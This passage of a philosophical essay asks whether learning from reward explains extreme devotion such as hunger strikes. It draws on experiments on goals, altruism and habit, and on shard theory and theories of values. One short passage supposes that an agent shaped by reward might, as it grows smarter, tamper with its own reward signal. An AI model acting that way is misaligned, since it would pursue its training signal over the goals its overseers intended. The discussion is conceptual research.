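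Nobody in Lau's experiments received a shock, although in the later ones 89% of participants rated their expectation of one at 3 or more out of 5. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes people who did shock themselves, while they were supposed to be entertaining themselves with their thoughts. Many said afterwards that they had been curious, for instance about how two kinds of shock differed. Some gave themselves so many shocks that they may have been testing how much they could endure. If so, endurance can become a goal even when it serves no cause, but these people could stop whenever they liked.

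Dieting resembles a hunger strike more closely, because a dieter refuses food she wants now for the sake of an idea about her health. If she would eat a moderately unhealthy dessert when it tasted good enough, but a very unhealthy one only when it was delicious, she is trading health against taste and must be combining them into something like a single sum. If she never eats dessert, however delicious, she is more likely to be following a rule. The same comparison would be informative about a hunger striker, but findings about dieters may not apply to him, because a dieter is choosing between foods to protect her body and will have dinner later, while he is refusing all food.

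### Choosing without computing value

Even if rewards for ideas and food affect the same circuits, the brain may not add them up. Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean the worth of a single thing on a scale that covers everything, from juice to leisure. This is closer to the learning rule's reward than to its value. They accept that people can work out such values when they need to, but doubt that people usually do.

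A thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange without knowing what either is worth. If she needed to get somewhere, she would take the car. People can also compare options on one feature at a time and stop as soon as one option is clearly better. If a hunger striker compares his options on loyalty first, he can decide before he considers food. This would explain why the size of the meal makes no difference to him, without assuming that he puts an enormous value on the cause.

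Some neurons fire more when an animal expects something better. Hayden and Niv argue that this pattern could have other causes. They compare the brain to a swarm of bees looking for a nest. Each scout checks only three or four of about twenty relevant features and recruits other bees if she likes the site. The swarm settles on the site that attracts followers fastest. A biologist could find activity in the swarm that rises with the quality of the site, even though no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

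In an early study of the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded strongly to a middling reward when the alternative was worse and weakly when the alternative was better. They seemed to reflect which reward the monkey preferred rather than what each was worth. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent worth on a common scale, two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml. The response should also stay the same if an animal comes to prefer an option merely from seeing it more often. When they wrote, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried the juice test.

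Hayden and Niv think that people may instead learn directly what to do. In an actor-critic model, the critic learns to predict how much reward a situation will bring, and the actor learns which action to take. If an action turns out better than predicted, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third, with a strength of 1 for that action and 0 for the other three. These strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

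Such a learner might also explain some of the results that Molinaro and Collins attribute to goals. It could come to favour the first middle symbol because picking it had often been the right choice. Molinaro and Collins tried a model that includes an actor on the three published data sets, and it fitted worse than theirs. But they left it out of the model comparison for their new experiment, so that experiment doesn't rule it out.

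An actor could also help explain why self-sacrifice persists under extinction, when its rewards stop. Suppose a striker's tendency to refuse food has a strength of 5, his tendency to eat has a strength of 2, and he follows the stronger one. Because his comrades praise him, his critic predicts that a day of loyalty will bring 10. Then the guards isolate him, and each day brings −1. The first error is −11. If the critic's α is 0.5, the next errors are −5.5, −2.75 and so on, for a total of −22. If each error changes the tendency to refuse food by a tenth of the error's size, that tendency falls by only 2.2, to 2.8. He keeps refusing because this is still stronger than his tendency to eat, and the critic now predicts −1 a day, so there are no more errors to weaken it.

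This protection is fragile, since a day that is worse than the last produces a new error, and a single meal would be much better than expected and would strengthen his tendency to eat. The striker is also not free from reward, because an actor still learns from reward prediction errors even though it needs no values for its actions. Hayden and Niv's argument therefore counts against the idea that the striker compares the value of the cause with the value of eating, but it leaves open whether reward made him someone who refuses food.

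A habit would not need reward if repeating an action were enough to strengthen it. Hayden and Niv cite Miller and colleagues (2019) among those who have proposed models of choice without valuation. As a simple illustration, suppose the habit of eating starts at a strength of 1 and the habit of refusing food starts at 0. Each refused meal reduces the eating habit by a tenth of its current strength and moves the refusing habit a tenth of the way to 1. After seven refused meals, eating is down to 0.48 and refusing is up to 0.52. If each refusal changed the habits by only a hundredth, refusing would become the stronger habit after 69 meals, or 23 days at three meals a day.

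Habit might therefore help explain how a hunger striker continues, but he needs some other reason to refuse the first meals. A dopamine signal alone wouldn't show whether that reason was reward. A signal that marked an action as unexpected, whether or not it turned out well, could also help build a habit, so researchers would have to check that the signal changed with the reward and not just with the action.

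### How far small stakes can take us

The participants in these experiments risked points, a mild shock or two hours without food, which is far less than a 66-day fast. Small experiments can still show whether something is possible. If a fractal can act as a reward within minutes, we can't rule out abstract ideas as rewards just because they are abstract. But these experiments don't show how strong such a reward can become.

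Molinaro and Collins's formula can be roughly applied to a hunger strike. Suppose a day of eating is worth 1 and a day of fasting −1, and the goal reward is 1 for keeping the fast and 0 for breaking it. Eating then brings 1 − ω and fasting brings ω − (1 − ω), or 2ω − 1. Fasting is better only if ω is greater than two-thirds, while the averages in the experiments were about a half. So an average participant who had the same ω in a hunger strike would eat. Some people presumably have a higher ω, but nobody knows whether it would stay the same as the stakes rose. It might fall as hunger took up more attention, or rise because a vow matters more to a person than a symbol on a screen does.

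Surveys of fighters and prisoners include people who have risked far more, but researchers can't randomly assign them to causes, comrades or cells, and no one can ethically run an experiment in which people might starve. Researchers could instead use records of past hunger strikes to check whether strikers gave in sooner when they lost contact with their supporters. The Maze strike would be of little use because it offers hardly any voluntary decisions to compare.

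### What each explanation predicts

The predictions of the five positions should differ most clearly when something changes that matters in only some of them. The surveys of Palestinians and Israelis have already tested offers of money, and a simple weighing of rewards does not easily explain the result. Evidence on the loss of approval is weaker because it comes from jihadists and gang members in Spanish prisons describing their own past.

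Illness and injury can damage reward circuits, which lets researchers study what those circuits do. According to *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, patients with damage to the orbital and medial parts of the prefrontal cortex can correctly explain moral principles and social conventions, and then break them. One possible reason is that the processes that select their goals have poor access to what they know about outcomes and the value of those outcomes. This counts against the view that a devoted person simply recalls a rule and follows it, since these patients can recall the rule. But the damaged areas do more than process reward, and the patients were not known for devotion to a cause.

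Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons and so affects the reward system more directly. *Impaired Formation and Expression of Goal-Directed and Habitual Control in Parkinson’s Disease* used a task in which people learned which of two keys opened a box with a picture of fruit inside and earned them points. Patients had trouble with both goal-directed and habitual control. A more relevant study would test whether people devoted to a cause before they fell ill become less devoted afterwards, and whether they lose interest in food to the same extent.

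The table gives the most natural prediction of each position, although a determined defender could often adjust it.

| Explanation | Approval ends for good | The cause becomes hopeless | Someone offers money | Illness or injury damages reward circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | Commitment fades, unless an internal model of approval protects it. Partly tested, in animals and simulated agents. | He stops if only victory had value for him, but may go on if loyalty did. Untested for causes. | A large enough sum persuades him. Tested in surveys, which mostly count against this. | He forms new commitments slowly and old ones weaken. Tested only on simple learning tasks. |
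| Innate social rewards | Pride keeps him going for a time and then fades. Partly tested, through prisoners' own accounts. | He goes on if people he admires would admire it. Untested. | He refuses in public but is more likely to accept in secret. Untested. | Damage to social circuits weakens his devotion but not his hunger. Untested. |
| Setpoints | Nothing changes, unless approval is one of his setpoints. Untested. | He gives up if his goal is victory, but not if it is integrity. Untested. | He accepts only if the money closes a larger gap than it opens. Partly tested, in surveys. | Food and the cause both attract him less. Untested. |
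| Predictive processing | He loses some confidence as others stop expecting loyalty, but regains some with each refusal. Untested. | He stops expecting victory but still expects to keep the fast. Untested. | He refuses if he is sure that he will, and is more likely to accept if he doubts himself. Untested. | If the damage lowers the precision of his vow, hunger wins. Untested. |
| Devotion without weighing | He remains devoted. Partly tested, through prisoners' own accounts. | He goes on if he is following a rule, but not if he acts for the result. Untested. | He refuses, and larger sums anger him more. Tested in surveys, mostly with hypothetical offers. | He keeps to his rule, even if he finds ordinary choices harder. Untested. |

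We would learn more about a person's goal than about which theory is right by seeing how they act when their cause is hopeless, because most of the positions allow for both people who want to win and people who want to stay loyal. A secret offer of money looks like a more useful test. Byrnes thinks that people feel some shame even when nobody is watching, but expects them to feel more when friends are. A person who follows a rule should refuse the money whether or not friends are watching.

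Researchers could repeat the auction in which Berns and colleagues let people sell their statements of belief, with half the participants selling in private and half in front of friends who share their beliefs. If people put a price on many more of their supposedly sacred beliefs in private, their apparent refusal to trade was partly a concern for approval. If privacy affected only the ordinary beliefs, that would strengthen the case for a separate kind of commitment. The experiment would need much larger payments than the original.

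## Whether people shaped by reward are pursuing reward

Suppose researchers ran that auction and found a man who would not sell his cause at any price, even in private. They could infer that he was not holding out for money or applause. But years of songs, funerals and praise might still have made him someone who refuses such offers. The objection's first premise, that reward "drives" everything people do, could mean that reward caused their motives or that reward is what they are after. A hunger strike is evidence against only the second claim.

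A woman who swims in the sea at fifty may love it because her parents took her there every summer and bought her ice cream. She may now just want to swim, rather than to get ice cream or a signal in her brain. Standard descriptions of reinforcement learning hide this difference by presenting an agent as both learning from reward and aiming to collect as much of it as it can.

### Butler on satisfaction

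*Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) defines psychological egoism as roughly the thesis that all of a person's intentional actions are ultimately self-interested. An ultimate desire is one that a person does not have as a means to something else. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wants an espresso and comes to want to go to Main Street only because they think it is the best place to get one. Egoists accept that people want to help others, but think people always want this as a means to some benefit for themselves.

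One argument for egoism is that people feel satisfied when they get what they want, so satisfaction must be what they wanted. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman writing in 1726, answered that satisfaction presupposes a desire for something else. News of the prisoners' victory would not satisfy a hunger striker unless he already wanted them to win, so the satisfaction cannot explain why he wanted it. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, make a similar point by distinguishing two forms of hedonism. The weak form, that reaching a goal always brings pleasure, is compatible with altruism. Egoists need to prove the strong form, that pleasure is always the goal.

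Butler's argument removes one reason to believe in egoism but does not refute it. Some pleasures need no earlier desire. A baby can enjoy sugar the first time he tastes it and then want more for the taste. People can also take up a desire because of the pleasure it will bring, as when someone starts supporting a football team to have something to cheer for.

Butler also pointed out that a person who wants revenge wants somebody else to suffer, which is a desire for neither his own good nor the other person's. Batson and Shaw add that someone might ultimately want to uphold a principle of justice. A hunger striker therefore doesn't have to be an altruist to be a counterexample to egoism. He might think that political prisoners should not have to wear a criminal's uniform.

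### Batson's experiments on escape

Batson and Shaw argue that even a large sacrifice may be selfish, because the benefits of heroism may grow with the size of the sacrifice. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may want to avoid the guilt of letting his comrades die, or expect a reward in heaven, or not realise that he will be killed. They argue that to identify which of two goals someone is pursuing, we have to see what he does when he can achieve one without the other. In their example, Suzie is suddenly attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders if she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she invites John instead of Frank, Frank can conclude that she was after the concert.

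Batson and his colleagues applied this reasoning to people who help a stranger in pain. In a 1981 experiment, students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals during a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was working with the researchers. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to mild shocks, and the experimenter asked the student watching to take her place. Some students knew that they would have to watch eight more trials if they refused, while others knew that they could leave. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. They made her values and interests very similar to the student's own to create more empathy, or very different to create less.

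If people help only to end their own distress, they should leave when they can, however much they feel for Elaine. If empathy makes them want her suffering to end, they should help even when they are free to go, because leaving won't end it. Both theories predict that students with little empathy will help less when leaving is easy. As altruism predicts, students who felt more empathy for Elaine were willing to take her place even when they could have walked out. Batson's group ran six experiments on this question, using two ways of making escape easy or hard and two kinds of need.

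The pattern did not hold in one variation, where students learned that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who reported considerable empathy then helped less if they could leave. This is compatible with altruism, because someone can sincerely want to help but want more to avoid pain. But it suggests that the altruistic motive in these experiments was fairly weak, and a motive too weak to make people accept painful shocks would not sustain anyone through 66 days without food.

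Egoists can reinterpret the results in several ways:

- *Other people's opinions.* Students may have feared that others would think badly of them, especially for abandoning someone they felt for. Fultz and colleagues tested this in 1986 with notes from a lonely student called Janet, whom participants could offer to spend time with. They told some participants that nobody else would read the notes and that Janet would never learn of a refusal. They told others that both she and the experimenter would know. Participants whom they had asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than the rest, whether or not anyone would find out.
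- *Guilt.* In a comment under *Not for the Sake of Selfishness Alone*, a reader suggests that students may have felt guiltier about refusing Elaine when they also had the easiest way out. But students with little empathy used that way out quite readily, so an egoist has to add that people feel this guilt mainly towards those they empathise with.
- *Memory.* Students who felt for Elaine may have expected to go on thinking about her after they left, so that only helping would end their distress. This is harder to dismiss, since nobody expects to forget a suffering parent by leaving the room. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to convince people that they would soon forget her.

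Byrnes's theory of approval would also predict the results with Janet, because a participant who is sure nobody will find out can still imagine what a friend would think of her. These experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people help only to impress others or escape an unpleasant sight, but weaker evidence against the idea that they want to avoid feeling ashamed.

### Unselfish desires with a selfish origin

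A person may learn from reward to have an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Piccinini and Schulz (2019) to classify desires by their source as well as their object. Learning from reward is so ancient that even sea slugs do it, and Piccinini and Schulz argue that it evolved because it benefits the animal that learns. They therefore say that a desire learned this way has an egoistic source, even if its object is someone else's good. They still count such a desire as altruistic, but call it "non-classical" altruism. Classical altruism comes from mechanisms that evolved to benefit others, or arises by accident.

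On this classification, the courier could be a non-classical altruist. Perhaps she came to care about her friends because she enjoyed their company and they were kind to her. The "taint" of egoism, as Piccinini and Schulz call it, would then lie in how her concern began. When she refuses to name her friends, she could want only their safety.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how reward could produce motives like hers. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, partly because they hoped to learn how to give AI systems good values. They use the example of a baby who enjoys juice. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* describes how he learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and finally to work out where it might be.

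At birth, the baby has built-in circuits that produce reward, but the connections in his neocortex, the outer part of the brain, are largely random. He moves about aimlessly until a lollipop ends up on his tongue. The sugar triggers reward, and a crude mechanism strengthens the brain activity that led up to it, perhaps whatever was new in the last 30 seconds. Some of this activity only made him twitch, which rarely leads to sugar, so later rewards do little to strengthen it. But some of it made him reach for a red disc he saw, and this connection grows stronger whenever reaching brings him a lollipop. If crying makes an adult bring the red disc closer, crying and reaching become part of one longer routine.

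Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for an influence on behaviour that becomes active only in certain contexts. The baby's lollipop shard is inactive when there is no sign of a lollipop. As he grows up, simple shards combine into larger ones that draw on a richer understanding of the world, and these can guide plans for things he cannot see. Shards often favour different actions, so an adult's choice is a compromise between them, a process Udell compares to bargaining.

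None of this requires the baby to think about reward. Turner says in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that someone pursues reward only if he would reliably choose, for example, reward without pizza over pizza without reward. A man on his way to eat pizza with friends may be thinking mostly that it will be fun to see them and that the pizza shop is nearby. When he takes a bite, reward makes such thoughts and decisions more likely in similar situations. If he had instead been thinking about how pizza would activate his reward circuits, reward could have strengthened that thought, and he might gradually have come to want reward for its own sake.

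Imagine that a young republican refuses to cooperate with the police 100 times and receives praise each time. He thinks about loyalty on 90 of these occasions and about being admired on 30. If both thoughts start with a strength of 1, and praise adds 0.1 to each thought that was present, loyalty ends up at 10 and admiration at 4. Praise has then made him a man who cares more about loyalty than about praise. (Turner later corrected this simple picture. In some learning methods, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations without necessarily strengthening the thoughts that came before them.)

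Turner argues that learning favours anything that regularly goes with reward as much as it favours seeking reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a red object, for example, learning favours both reaching red objects and seeking reward. Turner is replying to the objection that learning favours whatever brings in the most reward, and that people who deliberately seek reward should get the most. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making this their main ambition.

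Theorems also show that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour that yields the most reward, but these theorems don't apply to people. They assume a learner who tries everything, and a real agent that did so would quickly kill itself. Turner points out that if the theorems did apply to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would sooner or later draw everyone there.

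Shard theory has an explanation of why most people avoid heroin, although they know how rewarding it is. Udell says they foresee what would happen to everything else they care about if heroin strengthened their desire for more of it. In another of his examples, a student turns down the best law school because he expects it to make him more selfish. A hunger striker could have a similar reason to want food out of his sight, since one bite would break the fast and strengthen his urge to eat. Sands was glad when the pie was taken away, which fits this explanation, though he may just have disliked being tempted.

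### How far the theory applies to people

Turner added a note to his essay in 2023 saying that it concerns model-free learning. This restriction matters because a hunger striker can imagine the outcomes of his choice. If he scored each imagined future by how much reward he would receive, he would be pursuing reward, no matter how he had learned to do so. For Turner's conclusion to apply to him, he would have to score those futures by things like whether the prisoners win. He may well do so, but Turner's argument about model-free agents does not prove it.

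Turner also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza without the pleasure. He doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but people in this case still seem to care more about an experience than about what normally produces it. He concludes that people are usually weakly motivated by pleasure, so they may pursue it when they choose dinner but pursue something else when they join a movement.

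*Is It True for Humans?* finds that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory neglects top-down influences on how people learn values. In the fractal experiments by McDougle and colleagues, for instance, the goal came first and the reward followed. Udell himself admits that the theory has no good explanation of why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event. He thinks the theory will probably turn out to be wrong, simply because most new research programmes do.

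### A drug for the mathematician

Suppose someone offers the mathematician a drug that would make her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. If she were pursuing the feeling, she should take the drug. She would probably refuse, which raises the question of how learning from reward could produce someone who turns down so much of it.

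Byrnes answered this question in an online discussion. He doubts that proving the Riemann hypothesis is itself a primary reward, and guesses that she wants to prove it because it would satisfy her curiosity and bring her admiration. He thinks she might accept a pill that led her to understand some other important problem and be admired for it, which would give her both. She would refuse a false memory of the proof, which would give her neither. She would also refuse a pill that produced only the good feeling, much as she would refuse cocaine.

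In Byrnes's last variation, someone secretly tells her the proof and lets her take the credit. He thinks some people would accept, and others would refuse because they can't enjoy the thought of admiration they haven't earned.

In Byrnes's view, people mostly want the real things that have tended to come just before reward, not the reward signal. A person who refuses cocaine does so because she has to judge it with the values she has now. If she took the drug, its reward would change what she values, and she would probably want more. She can know this beforehand and still find the prospect repellent, so understanding how addiction works isn't enough to make someone an addict.

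One participant in the discussion was not convinced. He thought an agent shaped only by its own reward would tend to move closer to the source of that reward as it grew smarter, and that evolution must have given people their concern for the real world in some other way. Byrnes replied that such an agent could regard tampering with its reward as bad, because it would destroy what the agent cares about. His reply is coherent, but it works only if the agent comes to care about the right thing before it discovers that it can tamper with its reward. Many people become addicted to drugs, so this protection is far from complete.

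Byrnes's position also implies that reward could influence a person's current choice, not just her past learning, without being her goal. On his view, the courier keeps silent because the thought of betraying her friends feels terrible and the thought of protecting them feels good. These feelings motivate her, but her goal is to keep her friends safe.

### Are people's values too heritable for this?

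Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputes the claim that reward causes people's values. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argues that shard theory treats the newborn mind too much like a blank slate, with a few simple rewards and almost everything else left to experience. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40% and reports that religious and moral values are heritable too.

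Miller also argues that if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped everything else, heritability should fall as people grow older. But it often rises. For intelligence, it goes from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. This is a difficulty for learning theorists who think the boy in Belfast became a republican because his uncles rewarded him with applause.

Turner responds to this kind of objection by arguing that a trait can be heritable without being hardwired. Mathematical ability is heritable, but he doubts that evolution built mathematics into the brain. Genes might affect how a part of the brain is first wired or how well it learns, and so influence what a person ends up valuing. A commenter under Miller's post adds that innate rewards change with age, as when sex drive increases at puberty. Genes that affect rewards could therefore have effects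 that don't show in a small child.

Heritability also measures only differences between people. If every boy in a district grew up with the same songs and funerals, these could have shaped all of them and still explain none of the differences. Genes might then influence which boys became most devoted, perhaps by making some of them care more about approval or feel less fear, but they are unlikely to explain why boys a mile away were devoted to a different flag. Miller's evidence makes it implausible that upbringing alone explains why one prisoner volunteered for the hunger strike and another didn't, but reward could still have played a large role in how both came to care about Ireland.

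Miller also doubts that people resist pursuing reward as well as shard theorists suggest, since billions of people spend hours a day on social media, television and video games. A defender of shard theory replied that hardly anyone wants electrodes in the reward centres of their brain, although many have heard how pleasurable this could be. Both observations seem right, and a good theory has to explain why the same person can spend an evening on video games and refuse the electrodes.

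### Desire and a freely chosen death

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. If a man wants Irish freedom, his brain treats Irish freedom as a reward, and he doesn't need a further desire for the reward signal. The theory therefore doesn't imply egoism, but it does imply that he would stop wanting freedom if his reward system stopped treating it as a reward, whatever had happened to him as a boy. On Turner's account, reward would already have shaped his habits of thought by then, and those habits could go on guiding him for some time.

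To avoid the charge that his theory is empty, Schroeder needs a way to identify the reward system independently of what people choose, for instance by its role in learning. We could then find someone who sincerely pursued a cause that his reward system did not treat as a reward. Schroeder would have to say that this person was acting from habit or from an intention, such as a vow, and did not really want what he was working for.

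The claim that people always aim at reward they will receive themselves is hardest to defend when someone freely chooses to die. The courier can expect no reward after her execution. An egoist can still say that she chooses death to escape a life of guilt. But the courier would then have to expect guilt so bad and so lasting that the rest of her life would be worth less than nothing.

Batson's method suggests a thought experiment to test this explanation. Suppose the courier's captors offer her a pill that will erase her memory of the betrayal if she talks. She believes that the pill works and that nobody who survives will ever find out. The students had a similarly easy escape from Elaine, but they might have worried about remembering her. If the courier wants only to avoid guilt, she should talk and take the pill. If she refuses, she does so because she cares about what will happen to her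 friends, or about not being the one who betrays them, and not to secure a better future for herself.

Her refusal would not count against Byrnes, because the thought of taking the pill could feel like a betrayal to her now. It would not count against Schroeder either, since a brain can treat her friends' safety as a reward even if she will not live to see it. Her refusal also would not show whether reward taught her to care about her friends. To find that out, we would have to look at her childhood and at people with similar genes who grew up differently. We would need the same evidence whether she had died for her friends or only lent them money.

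## What follows for theories of where values come from

Researchers with all this evidence about the courier would know what her parents praised and whom she admired at fifteen, and could explain how she came to put her friends' safety above her own life. A theory of her values would still have to identify which of the things she wants are her values, since she also badly wants to live. To cover people like her and the hunger striker, it must allow for values that persist after the rewards that produced them are gone. It should also explain why people act on such a value when almost everything else they want counts against it.

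### Values that outlast their rewards

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues against the simplest theory, that people value whatever they choose. It describes a test in which children point at either a tray of two treats or a tray of five, and receive the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, although they understand the rule, and so get two. The theory would imply that they prefer two treats to five, which is an odd conclusion.

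Sotala proposes that a person's values are concepts that sum up situations in which she has received reward, and that she now values these concepts for their own sake. He thinks the brain stores its estimates of future reward at least partly in how good or bad a concept feels. Instrumental values lose their appeal when they stop leading to the original reward, while intrinsic values remain appealing. On this account, loyalty has become an intrinsic value for a hunger striker.

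But food should also feel better to the hunger striker as he starves, just as rats come to like very salty tastes when their bodies are short of salt. He would then have two strongly attractive concepts, loyalty and bread, and the theory doesn't determine which one he acts on. Sotala admits that he can't yet make new predictions or fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. Nor does he explain why loyalty would become intrinsically valuable to one prisoner and stay instrumental for another on the same wing.

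*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) gives a more exact account of how one value comes to override the rest. Rigoli starts with basic values, which are innate and include food, esteem and the welfare of other people. An ultimate value is a general rule or goal, such as "follow God's commandments", that tends to bring basic rewards in many different situations. A person unconsciously uses Bayesian inference to work out which of several candidates would best serve basic values, then pursues that one as an end in itself. Rigoli's main example is Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury.

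In simplified form, each candidate gets a score:

score = initial appeal × sum over situations of (chance of the situation × chance of reward in it)

Suppose the boy in Belfast has two candidate values, loyalty and comfort, with the same initial appeal. He expects to spend 60% of his life among family and friends, 30% in trouble with the police and 10% in prison protests. In those situations, loyalty brings reward with a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, and comfort with a probability of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Leaving out the initial appeal, loyalty scores 0.70 and comfort 0.49, so he adopts loyalty. Years later, when he is on hunger strike, comfort would be far more likely to bring him reward, but he stays loyal because he selected loyalty as a rule for his whole life.

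Rigoli thinks the brain may have evolved to work like this because general rules save effort. Someone who follows "do not lie" needn't calculate the effects of every possible lie. The price is that a rule that works well in most situations can be disastrous in a few, and Rigoli accepts that people may even die for such a rule. (His example is someone who accepts death to promote free trade.)

However, the model does not easily explain why the striker keeps fasting. Rigoli adds the influence of cues to explain why an alcoholic who cares most about his family may still give in when he sees a drink. A strong cue makes the person judge the candidates mainly by the situation it brings to mind. If a prison dinner tray is 18 times as likely to appear during a protest as in the boy's other situations, seeing one raises the weight of the protest from 10% to 67%. Loyalty's score then drops to 0.32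 and comfort's rises to 0.62, so the model predicts that he will eat. The staff who put large meals in front of Sands were supplying this kind of cue. Rigoli allows that cues affect some people much less than others, but saying that the striker is one of those people comes close to restating what needs explaining, which is that he can resist food.

A similar problem arises if the striker repeats the calculation when he has only a few weeks left, all of them spent starving. Rigoli could reply that people mostly settle their ultimate values when they are young, though he leaves the details of the learning to future work. He also expects people to pursue an ultimate value more vigorously if it was clearly better than the alternatives. With the numbers above, loyalty has a probability of only 59%, so the boy should pursue it rather half-heartedly. On this account, a determined striker must have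 found the alternatives much worse. Rigoli gives a similar description of religious people who suffer to atone for their sins. They do it vigorously because they expect hell or contempt if they don't, but they are still miserable.

### Values in what people notice

On the accounts so far, values matter when a person has to choose. Haas thinks evaluation starts much earlier. In her view, the brain automatically rates things as better or worse for the person's current goals, and these ratings help select what the person perceives, attends to and remembers. For example, when each eye sees a different picture, people experience the two pictures in alternation. They tend to see a picture associated with reward first or for longer, and if one picture is associated with punishment, the other dominates.

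If Haas is right, a hunger striker's commitment could affect what he notices before he considers whether to eat. Food might also be worth less to him while he is trying to fast, much as coffee is worth less to Haas when she is trying to sleep. But this doesn't explain where the goal of fasting came from, and Haas deliberately takes no position on how the brain assigns reward in the first place.

Her claim is also hard to test on a hunger striker. She argues that evaluation is widespread in the mind, but not that it guides all mental selection, because she thinks the evidence for that stronger thesis is lacking. A man who kept a vow without evaluating anything would refute the stronger thesis, but researchers would have to find a good number of such cases to refute the weaker one. She could therefore accept much of what Atran believes about devoted actors.

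Some philosophers think a person's values lie partly in how she divides up possibilities. Suppose two prisoners are given the same tray of food. One considers whether to start with the pie or the beans, while the other considers whether to continue a hunger strike for Ireland or give in. Even if both feel the same way about pie and about Ireland, they may act differently because they are choosing between different options.

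These divisions reflect more than what a person currently finds rewarding, though a reward theorist could dispute this. In a well-designed robot, they would depend only on reward. A robot that has to get out of a hedge maze needs a map of the paths, one that trims the hedges needs to know how tall they are, and an engineer who knew what each robot was rewarded for could work out which map to give it. People's divisions have other sources as well. French speakers who watch a film of someone walking are more likely than German speakers to feel that a new event begins when the walker changes direction, apparently because the two languages use verbs differently. A former prisoner who no longer cares about the republican cause may still notice, whenever he buys a shirt, whether it looks like a uniform. This affects what he buys, but we couldn't discover it from his current rewards. On this view,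 we therefore can't work out a person's values from the reward system alone.

This would explain how a hunger striker can refuse food without weighing it against anything, since he doesn't consider "just eating" an option. If he began to doubt the cause but still saw every meal as a surrender, he would be ambivalent. He could resolve the ambivalence by changing either his opinion of the cause or how he sees meals.

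It is hard to decide which divisions express values. A guard who records every refused meal divides the day much as the hunger striker does, without sharing his commitment. The government also influenced how the prisoners saw their choices when it made the uniform a sign of being an ordinary criminal. A recruit may start sorting people into the loyal and the treacherous simply because he lives among people who do. If this habit is already part of what he values, the view has the uncomfortable consequence that he has some reason to care about the cause before he has heard an argument for it.

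### Does a value's history undermine it?

Tracing the boy's republicanism to his uncles' applause may seem to explain it away. He thinks Irish freedom is worth dying for because people rewarded him for acting as if it were. They would have rewarded him whether or not it was, and a mile away other boys earned applause for the opposite loyalty. According to the debunking argument, his conviction is therefore no evidence that the cause is worth dying for, and he should stop trusting that conviction once he knows how he came to hold it.

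Rigoli discusses a Marxist view in which the ruling class uses ethical ideals to disguise its economic interests. He agrees that ideals can develop from people's interests without their noticing, but he disagrees that the ideals are only a disguise. For example, a factory owner may have come to believe in free trade because it made him rich, and may now sincerely support it even when it costs him money.

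The standard reply to debunking is that how a belief arose and whether it is justified are separate questions. A girl who learned her times tables for sweets still knows that seven eights are fifty-six. The mathematician may have chosen her subject because a teacher praised her, but that doesn't affect whether her proofs are valid. Likewise, whether the Maze prisoners should have been allowed to wear their own clothes depends on facts about prisons and politics, and on what is fair, not on how their families influenced them.

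This reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the whole problem. The girl can check her answer by counting, and the boy can check whether the police mistreat people in his district. But when he asks whether freedom is worth a life, he has to rely on other values that he also acquired. Knowing how he acquired them gives him a reason to look for independent support, for instance by finding out whether people raised differently accept his arguments. If they don't, he should be less confident, which matters a great deal when he can't undo a mistake.

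Reflection may not be neutral either. In *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion, Quintin Pope suggests that people's older values influence which new ones they adopt. Someone who learned early that stealing is wrong may reject utilitarianism because it could permit robbing a bank for a good purpose, or may accept only a version that forbids this. Similarly, a striker who reconsiders his loyalty would judge it partly by the standards of a loyal man.

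But if a history of reward were enough to discredit a value, very few values would be left. People fear death because ancestors who feared it had more descendants, and they would fear it whether or not life was worth living. The debunking argument would undermine the hunger striker's reason to eat as well as his reason to fast. Some attachments also don't depend on a belief that could turn out to be false. A man can, for example, love his home town without thinking it is better than other towns.

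It would be different if the striker learned that his leaders had staged all the praise to produce martyrs. Ireland's claim to freedom would be as good or bad as before, but he might well refuse to die for people who had used him like that.

Rigoli's theory suggests that we can also criticise an ultimate value by asking whether it still serves basic ones. He thinks, for example, that people in rich societies might do better with some goal other than getting richer. A hunger striker's loyalty would fail this test badly. However, the test assumes that basic values should take priority over ultimate ones, and explaining how the striker acquired both can't show that they should.

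### Hunger, conviction and a person's good

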